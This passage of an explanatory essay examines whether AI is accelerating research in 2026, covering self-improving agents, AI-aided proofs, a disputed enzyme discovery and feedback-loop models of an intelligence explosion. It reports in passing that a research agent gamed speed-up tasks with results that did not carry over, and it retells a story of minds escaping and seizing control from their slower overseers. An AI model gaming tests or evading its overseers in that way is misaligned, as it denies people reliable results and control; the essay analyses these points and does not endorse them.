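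A separate language model sorted 263 of the agents' submissions by what they changed. In 141, the agent adjusted only settings such as training length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example by giving it a different objective or different data. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger agents made such changes more often, so part of the difference may come from the agents' ability.

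Agents also changed the learning method more often when they had more time to reason, in 8 per cent of submissions at the lowest reasoning setting and 64 per cent at the highest. It seems that agents often had the knowledge to make a deeper change but did not attempt one.

The most successful submissions mainly applied known methods where the original researchers had not. In one project, the researchers had trained a model by trial and error to solve a board puzzle. Several agents instead generated many puzzles, labelled the best move at each step and trained the model to imitate those moves, which gave perfect scores. In another project, the researchers had removed parameters from a trained model in a single pass. One agent then trained the reduced model on the original model's output, which lowered its perplexity from 53 to about 13.

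These were sensible decisions, but they weaken the argument that the gains will carry over to later systems. Imitating perfect moves works only when a program can already find them, so it would not help a model learn to solve unsolved problems. The agents found a better way to do this particular task, not a better general method of reinforcement learning.

### An agent that rewrites a research agent

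Developers can improve the program that surrounds a model instead of changing how the model learns. This program, called a harness, determines what the model sees, which of its ideas get pursued and how the results are checked. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI in which one agent rewrites another's harness.

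In AIDE², a rewriting agent proposed a change, and the modified agent worked on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget. If its solutions scored better on hidden data than those of the best version so far, it became the new version to improve. Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

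The improvement extended beyond the tasks that AIDE² used for selection. On four other benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final version matched or beat the human-built agent. It also cheated less on a separate set of programming tasks, where the share of cases in which it produced a speed-up that looked good in isolation but did not carry over to real training runs fell from 55 to 32 per cent.

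Most of the changes used familiar ideas. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so it could get stuck refining one approach. The final version divided its effort among five approaches, using a formula published in 2002 for balancing promising options against neglected ones. It also gave the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made prompts up to 50 times shorter. One new rule had no effect because it never changed which solution the agent chose.

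The comparison between eight days and two years is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent that did the rewriting was the same one Weco had spent two years developing. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which had learned from the published literature on search methods. AIDE² therefore had access to much of the human knowledge it appeared to do without, which let it make further progress quickly by using computing power in place of engineers' time.

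### Whether the improved agent was better at improving

AIDE² became better at research tasks, but by Wen's standard it counts as recursive only if it also became better at making improvements. The eight-day run could not test this because the agent that proposed the rewrites stayed the same.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They had the version that AIDE² reached after 47 steps rewrite a copy of itself. For comparison, the human-built agent rewrote the same starting version. Each agent did three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one.

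The evolved agent did reach its final level sooner, after roughly 20 steps instead of 40. With only three runs each, this could easily be chance, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. A small advantage would be hard to detect because results vary between runs and each run is expensive. But there was clearly no jump large enough to make each round of improvement much faster than the last.

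The language models also stayed fixed, so the test covers only one part of self-improvement. A better harness can make fuller use of a model's abilities, but eventually further progress would probably require a better model. A company could use the improved agent to help train one, but Weco's test didn't measure how useful that would be.

The tests that guide such a loop may also stop being useful. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that self-improving agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can measure. Researchers at Cambridge, with collaborators at NVIDIA and Flower Labs, have proposed a way past this limit. In AIDE², people chose the research tasks and the hidden data, so a much longer run might need people to supply harder tasks, or an AI that could write good ones.

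## New results in mathematics and biology in 2026

Weco's agent improved mostly by applying methods that people had already published. In mathematics, AI went well beyond published results in 2026 and solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades. But a new proof can still rely heavily on older mathematics, a person's guidance, or both.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the subject that Ramanujan knew too little about, and holds that all of them, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly ½. This limits how irregular the primes can be. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, then for every *x* above about 2,700,

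|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* × log *x* ÷ 8π.

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. The estimate li(*x*) is too high by about 38,000 at that point. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error there must be below 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. A week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

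The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a related problem, counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most 100 solutions. Repeated zeros involve derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

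In his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that he combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a similar situation for the real problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof imitates repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*.

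According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. But in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) can't tell how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill at directing AI and how much reflects better models and more computing power. Anthropic reported that in August, Claude was asked to resolve the hypothesis and produced only a partial result about the zeta function. Since Anthropic's models may have improved by November, comparing the two results doesn't show how much Alpöge contributed. A better test would give the November model the problem without expert guidance and the same amount of computing power.

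The proof's reliance on earlier mathematics is much clearer. Terence Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that it used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and other fields. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

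The code directly uses only one outside library, Mathlib, in which volunteers have spent years writing standard mathematics in Lean. The formal statement of the hypothesis also comes from Mathlib. A human author could have cited published theorems that Mathlib lacks, but this proof had to include a full proof of each one it used.

The original proof may have been longer than necessary. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten version, also made with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) puts the rewrite at about 300,000 lines in a readable edition and 76,000 in a compact one. Even the readable edition is less than a fiftieth as long as the original.

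The proof also built on work by another company's AI. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI published an AI-generated argument related to Stepanov's, and ends with the full proof on 16 November. One AI's discovery became another's starting point in under six weeks. Human knowledge accumulates in the same way, but much more slowly. A person noticed the connection in this case, though noticing it doesn't obviously require a person.

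### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have relied on it since the 1970s, but nobody had proved that its equations define a consistent quantum theory in four dimensions. One approach is to replace space and time with a grid, on which everything is finite, and then show that the results converge as the grid gets finer. In a long series of papers in the 1980s, Tadeusz Bałaban proved bounds on some of the quantities involved but did not complete the construction.

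On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists when it contains no matter particles. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, which solves half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

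The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts had made the same complaint about the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known. Missing credit is unfair to the people who did the earlier work, and it also makes an AI look more independent of human knowledge than it is.

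But a result can use other people's work and still be original. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Timothy Gowers said the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human deserved credit for the solution itself. Human mathematicians also rely on earlier work for nearly everything they prove.

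### The Unique Games proof

One of the October papers proved a conjecture that Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns large sets of variables, each with *k* possible values, and rules that link pairs of variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. With seven values, a rule might be *x* − *y* = 3, with counting wrapping from 6 back to 0. If all the rules are compatible, it is easy to find a solution by trying each value for one variable and using the rules to work out the rest. This method fails if a few of the rules are incompatible.

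The Unique Games Conjecture holds that for any small ε, if *k* is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish sets of rules where some choice of values satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from sets where no choice satisfies more than a fraction ε. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also solve a huge range of other problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. A method from the 1990s can split any network in two so that the number of links cut is at least about 87.8 per cent of the maximum possible. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

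The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages she sent Aaronson, her husband, on the night of the release. Proofs in this area usually write each variable's value in a highly redundant code, so that checking a few symbols exposes most violations. Moshkovitz said that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike the two standard ones, the long code and the short code.

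Of the three cases, this is the strongest example of an idea that did not come from people. That assessment is a first impression of a paper that Moshkovitz found impossible to read without AI help, and a precursor to the code may still turn up in a neglected article. People devised the overall plan of encoding values and testing them with random noise. The new part was a component that specialists had failed to find even though they knew what it had to do.

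Moshkovitz also complained that the paper kept mentioning earlier work without explaining why it applied, and that many of its citations were irrelevant. Because OpenAI's papers also omit work they depend on, their reference lists are a poor guide to what the model used, and only someone who understands the proof can trace where its ideas came from.

### Counting solved problems

Three famous proofs might be exceptions, so several people have tried to measure the wider trend. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

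djbinder found no support for one possible explanation, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which may require more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

METR researchers were more cautious in August, before the largest releases. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), they judged that mathematics had probably sped up but that this was hard to measure. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas within a year, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. As a crude alternative measure, they counted solutions to problems on existing lists, such as David Hilbert's and Ben Green's. Those problems were chosen before AI had solved any of them, so the choice could not have favored problems with known AI solutions.

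The same study shows how a simple count can mislead. People and AI systems were reporting many more software security flaws than before, but the rise was generally smaller for more severe flaws, and databases of flaws that attackers had exploited grew much more slowly. djbinder's ranking partly avoids this problem by focusing on questions that mathematicians often discuss.

Rediscovery can also inflate a count of newly solved problems. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, a website that tracks the problems posed by Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved". Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some had been solved years earlier but were still listed as open. Such mistakes are less likely with famous problems, because many specialists would know about a solution.

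Reports of successes also leave out failures. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them (about 9 per cent). A low success rate matters less for a model than for a person, because each attempt costs little money and a proof checker can reject bad ones. The model's success with mostly single prompts also shows that expert guidance like Alpöge's is often unnecessary once someone has stated the problem.

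Stating good problems may become a bottleneck. Tao (2026) argues that mathematicians are using up fruitful open problems faster than they can replace them. Anyone can generate endless questions, such as the value of a very distant digit of pi, but most of the answers would teach us nothing.

At the recent pace, the other 68 problems in djbinder's top 100 would last about 13 months. This is a rough lower estimate, since they are probably harder than the first 32. Good problems are a less obvious part of accumulated human knowledge than text, but people built up both slowly and AI can use both quickly. AI might also learn to pose good problems, but that is harder to train than proving theorems because no program can score how fruitful a question will be.

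### A CRISPR-like enzyme system

Bacteria use CRISPR systems to recognise and cut the DNA of viruses, and biologists have turned them into tools for editing genes. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR by searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The agents ran for about 20,000 hours in total, roughly the hours one person would work in ten years at a full-time job.

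Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude while using it, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). There are several ways this could have happened:

- **Exposure:** the Copenhagen conversations could have reached the model through training. Anthropic denies this. It told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.
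- **Guidance:** people could have pointed the agents towards the right part of the databases. Mestre, who did not allege deliberate copying, thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.
- **Rediscovery:** both groups could have found the same system independently. They could search the same public databases and knew what earlier CRISPR discoveries looked like, the conditions under which Merton expected multiples.

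The resemblance between the two findings doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because all three would produce it. The agents' instructions and search logs would be more informative. If someone had told the agents to look near a particular family of genes, guidance would explain much of the result. If they had compared millions of sequences and reached this one through steps that others could repeat, rediscovery would be more plausible. Even then, the agents would have depended on decades of work by the people who collected and sequenced the DNA.

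A proof checker can't settle such a dispute in mathematics either, because it shows only whether a proof is correct, not where its ideas came from. Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about a day, but weeks after Anthropic's announcement, nobody knew what the enzyme system did. To find out, biologists have to produce the enzymes, put them in cells or test tubes, and see what they act on, and cells take time to grow whether a person or an AI designed the experiment.

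### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that accumulated knowledge can slow human researchers down, because each generation has to learn more than the last before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising, and specialists then have to work in teams.

American patent records fit this account. Jones found that inventors' average age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors were also becoming less likely to switch fields, and their teams were growing by about 17 per cent per decade. In a later study of Nobel laureates and great inventors, he estimated that they typically began active research at about 23 at the start of the twentieth century and about 31 at its end. For someone who works until 65, that shortens a research career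 from 42 years to 34.

A language model largely avoids this burden, because every copy starts with what the original learned, whereas each new mathematician has to learn the subject from the beginning. One model has also been trained on a far wider range of material than any specialist team has read. The Riemann proof, for example, uses some advanced theory that Alpöge says he has little mastery of, but Claude did not need to spend years learning it.

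This may account for part of the burst of results in 2026. If many problems had gone unsolved for lack of someone who knew two distant fields well, a widely read model could solve them in quick succession once it reasoned reliably enough. That would be the kind of culture overhang described earlier, and progress could slow when those problems ran out. The new code in the Unique Games proof suggests that AI can do more than combine what it has read, but we can't tell how much more from one construction.

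Reading also relieves only part of the burden, because a model still lacks what researchers never wrote down. Human researchers now have to learn AI's results as well as their predecessors'. After congratulating Alpöge, Persiflage said that "the work on RH can begin", meaning the work of understanding the proof.

### How far thought can replace observation

The contrast between the Riemann hypothesis and the enzyme system raises the question of whether a sufficiently intelligent AI would need experiments at all. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a human civilisation, much cleverer than ours, that lives inside a computer simulation. Its people notice the stars flickering in a pattern that encodes a series of pictures from the aliens who run the simulation. The people think so much faster than the aliens that three alien days last half a billion years for them.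 They work out the physics of the outside world from a few pictures and take control of it before the aliens suspect anything.

Yudkowsky argues that people waste most of the information in what they see. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely one.

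The blogger titotal objects, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), that much simpler laws would explain the same pictures. A short calculation supports this. If the apple's height in three equally spaced frames is *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, the frames reveal its acceleration through

*h*₁ − 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ = −*gt*²,

where *t* is the time between frames and *g* is the strength of gravity. That is a single number, and countless laws are consistent with it. In a tenth of a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about 5 centimetres. Relativity changes this by roughly one part in 1.4 billion, which is less than the width of an atom, while one pixel might cover a millimetre. The images contain essentially no evidence for relativity over Newton, and no amount of thought can extract evidence that isn't there.

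Yudkowsky could reply that he claimed only that the reasoner would think of relativity, and that it could do so by considering every simple law. But the number of candidates doubles with each extra bit needed to write a law down. About 10⁶⁰ candidates are 200 bits long, far too many for any real computer to test one by one. The people in the story avoid such a search partly because they begin with a scientific civilisation's mathematics and physics, so their success depends on accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence.

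The story is more convincing for data that people have collected but not fully understood. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, and it now often saves biologists months of work on a new protein. Similarly, a better reasoner might use existing DNA data to narrow the possible functions of Claude's enzyme system from hundreds to two or three, though someone would still have to run an experiment to find out which is correct.

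## What the answer means for forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume that better AI speeds up AI research enough to keep the process going. A shortage of anything AI can't supply for itself, including human knowledge, would weaken that effect. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues turn the assumption into a testable condition and roughly estimate that AI research does not yet meet it.

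### The feedback loop

The condition depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in a result when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If 1 per cent more fertiliser raises a harvest by 0.3 per cent, the elasticity is 0.3.

The loop begins with algorithmic efficiency, or how little training computation a developer needs to reach a given ability. Higher efficiency lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips. That model does more of the company's research, which raises efficiency again. The strength of the loop is the product of three elasticities:

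- **Return to research:** how much efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. This allows for ideas becoming harder to find.
- **Response of research effort to capability:** how much more research gets done when models become 1 per cent more capable.
- **Response of capability to efficiency:** how much more capable models become when efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three values is greater than one. Suppose they are 2.0, 0.8 and 0.8 (invented numbers). A 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes models 0.8 per cent more capable, which raises research effort by 0.64 per cent and efficiency by a further 1.28 per cent. The next round adds 1.64 per cent to efficiency, and the one after that adds 2.10 per cent.

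Now suppose that good training data becomes scarce, so each gain in efficiency improves models only half as much. The last factor falls to 0.4 and the product to 0.64. The same initial gain now leads to further gains of 0.64, 0.41 and 0.26 per cent. AI still helps with research and efficiency still rises, but its growth slows unless the company adds people, chips or data, so a data shortage can prevent an explosion without stopping progress.

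Full automation doesn't guarantee a product above one either. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, even a loop with no people in it can slow down. This is a reason to doubt the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more strictly than most writers, to mean capability that becomes infinite in a finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration would transform AI long before capability became infinite.

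### Estimating the strength of the loop

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return to research 1. From the scores of past models and the computation used to train them, they estimate the last factor at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. The condition is then

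1 × (response of research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1.

Each extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI was not clearly making engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.0866), and the product is 0.56.

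In a note published by METR, two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the answer depends on each one.

| Assumption changed | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Research effort rose twofold, not fourfold | 0.28 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year, not threefold | 0.38 |
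| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |

A fourfold gain is probably too high an estimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that a literal fourfold gain would make AI as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Research also needs chips, so even a real fourfold gain in labour would raise total research effort less than fourfold.

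Anthropic's figures on code don't settle the question. Its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if each line is as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with his modelling, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain.

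Research effort may also be growing faster than the calibration assumes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If efficiency didn't also grow faster, the return on research effort has fallen.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Early coding agents saved little time and the latest ones save much more, so each new point may already be worth more than 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

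The last row of the table depends most directly on human knowledge. The threefold figure leaves out most of the benefit of better training data, whereas Anson Ho's tenfold estimate includes it. If AI can improve data as well as it improves algorithms, the tenfold figure is the better one to use, and the loop may already be strong enough. If better data requires experts to write examples and tests, AI can speed up only part of the progress in Ho's estimate, and the product is lower. These estimates come from different studies and may not be compatible, so the table is better evidence of uncertainty than of an acceleration already under way.

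Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering pretraining text, one of the two main kinds of data work, to give a one-time boost. They think developers could keep doing the other, expanding the supply of data for later training, partly by having AI design the training environments.

### Faster research without broader ability

The feedback loop requires only skill at AI research, which is different from skill at law, medicine or running a factory. Cunningham and colleagues therefore describe a case in which AI research accelerates but broad ability does not, because data for other fields is scarce.

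Suppose that algorithmic efficiency doubles once this year, twice next year and four times the year after. In AI research, each doubling helps as much as the last, so the loop keeps accelerating. In other fields, models are running short of things to learn from, and the gain from each doubling falls from 4 points this year to 2 next year and 1 the year after, so broad ability rises by 4 points every year. An outsider would see steady progress in most jobs while AI research sped up enormously. If the gain per doubling fell any faster, progress outside AI research would slow down.

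AI's record in 2026 partly fits this picture. AI systems solved famous mathematical problems in quick succession, while biologists still had to find out what Claude's enzyme system did. But acceleration in a few fields might spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover much more data-efficient ways to learn, including ways for models to keep learning after release. That would reduce the shortage of data in every other field.

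The acceleration could also be brief. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can at most double its speed on that chip. AI might improve such easily tested parts of training first, causing a spurt of progress that ends as those parts approach their limits. For the acceleration to continue, AI would have to improve parts where ideas are expensive to test, such as the design of the network.

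### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

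The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make comparisons with Anthropic's models misleading.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less sure how much AI contributed. Its figure of perhaps 80 per cent applies to the current acceleration, and it thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed.

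Progress can speed up without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering. A new training method can raise the pace whether people or AI discovered it.

Forecasts also depend on whether Anthropic's progress jumped once or is still speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. In that case, some of the apparent doubling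 was a one-time gain.

Even a lasting doubling would not show self-sustaining acceleration, because METR didn't observe Anthropic with its staff, chips and other outside inputs held fixed. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck, such as computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the finding more cautiously, as no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of METR's analysis, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR could test for bottlenecks.

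The finding is also weakest for tasks where human knowledge is most likely to be a bottleneck. Anthropic's index covers tasks whose answers a program or model can check, and a model can practise such tasks without much new human data. Scores on the benchmarks are close to the maximum. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later study of public models, warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

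The acceleration may already matter for safety. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How much faster the researchers must be

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the people doing the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates this speed-up by working backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence.

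Progress comes from better algorithms and more training computation. Suppose each used to contribute half. For total progress to double while computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast, because ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

Improving algorithms takes human labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, research effort is the square root of their product, so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate from between four and nine times to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the remaining ones take more work.

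Some Anthropic staff gave a higher figure, twelve, in informal polls, but METR put little weight on these polls because people had answered without much thought. Cotra's estimate also attributes nearly all the acceleration to AI. If other causes account for more of it, researchers could be working much more slowly than the estimate implies.

Cotra's article says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but whether it will compound is uncertain. If labour and chips matter equally, as she assumes, ten times as much labour produces only 3.2 times as much research effort. That is about 7 per cent per point over the 16 points in the earlier calibration, less than half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. A company's researchers can therefore be extremely productive while its self-improvement loop still fades. The gain from the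 newest models could be higher than this average, but checking that would require Anthropic to publish how much each one adds.

### Forethought's software-only explosion

Researchers at Forethought think AI could improve its software so rapidly that an intelligence explosion would not need more chips. In a 2025 report, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that once AI can fully automate AI research, a software explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into one.

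This forecast assumes that AI can make up for missing human knowledge by learning from less data, so that a data shortage slows progress by less than half. Halving the pace of progress doesn't have the same effect as halving an elasticity, which cut the product from 1.28 to 0.64 in the example. A constant slowdown leaves the elasticity unchanged, so a shortage lowers it only if the shortage gets worse as models improve.

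Forethought's forecast therefore depends less on how severe the shortage is than on whether it grows. Developers could test whether it is growing by giving successive models the same job and measuring how much experience each needs to reach a fixed standard. The job would have to be one that few people have written about, such as operating a new kind of factory machine.

Forethought's position would be much stronger if the amount of experience models need to learn a new job kept falling. If models became far better at AI research but still needed thousands of demonstrations for each new job, a narrow acceleration would be more likely. Small experiments have made training more data-efficient, but developers have not yet shown that these gains hold at the scale of leading models.

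A data-efficient learner could also disappoint for the reason Byrnes gives, because it might still be poor at choosing which ideas to pursue.

### Erdil and Barnett on learning from deployment

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who founded the training-environment company Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu, expect very rapid change to come by a different route. In 2025 they argued that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy rather than research. They think AI can't acquire the necessary skills in a laboratory, so companies have to deploy it widely and learn from the resulting data. Mechanize would benefit from demand for such data.

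Deployment can supply knowledge that nobody has written down. A model that helps run a thousand warehouses can record which delivery plans failed and how experienced managers corrected them. The next model can learn from those records, do the job better and win more customers, which produces more records. Pope also listed AI gathering its own data as one way progress could accelerate sharply.

Cunningham and colleagues include this route in a larger version of their model, where more capable AI earns money that pays for chips and data. Self-sustaining acceleration depends on the sum of several loops. Suppose the research loop contributes 0.64, spending on training chips and data 0.20, and spending on chips for research 0.25. The total is 1.09, so progress accelerates, although no single loop would be enough.

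But turning money into chips and useful records takes time. A company has to win customers, and the customers have to reorganise their work before AI can learn much from it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. That suggests a weak loop through the economy as a whole. The loop within AI companies is stronger, since their revenue has grown about threefold a year and pays for some of their spending on chips and data.

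The records may also be less useful than they seem, because a mistake that both the model and its human checkers missed may go unnoticed for years. Many business customers don't let AI companies train on their data.

Erdil and Barnett's forecast would look much less likely if models became good at running warehouses without training on warehouse records, perhaps through simulations or by transferring skills from other fields. It would look more likely if models improved fastest in the jobs where companies had collected the most results, even after allowing for how easy the work is to check. AI companies could publish this comparison without revealing customers' data.

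If Erdil and Barnett are right, an intelligence explosion would be easier to see coming than the software-only explosion Forethought describes. AI would be doing a large share of ordinary work before progress became extremely fast, and governments and competitors could watch that change happen. In a software-only explosion, most of the change might take place inside one company.

### Whether experiments limit the speed

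Both routes could run short of computing power for experiments. If reasoning can't replace those experiments, speeding it up soon stops helping.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. It measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and AI then multiplies labour while the number of chips stays the same. Their formula gives the following increases in research effort:

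| *σ* | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

When *σ* is below 1, computing power is a strict bottleneck, because no amount of labour can raise research effort beyond a fixed limit. Whitfill and Wu show that a software-only explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that fairly implausible, since it would mean a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. When *σ* is above 1, an explosion is at least possible.

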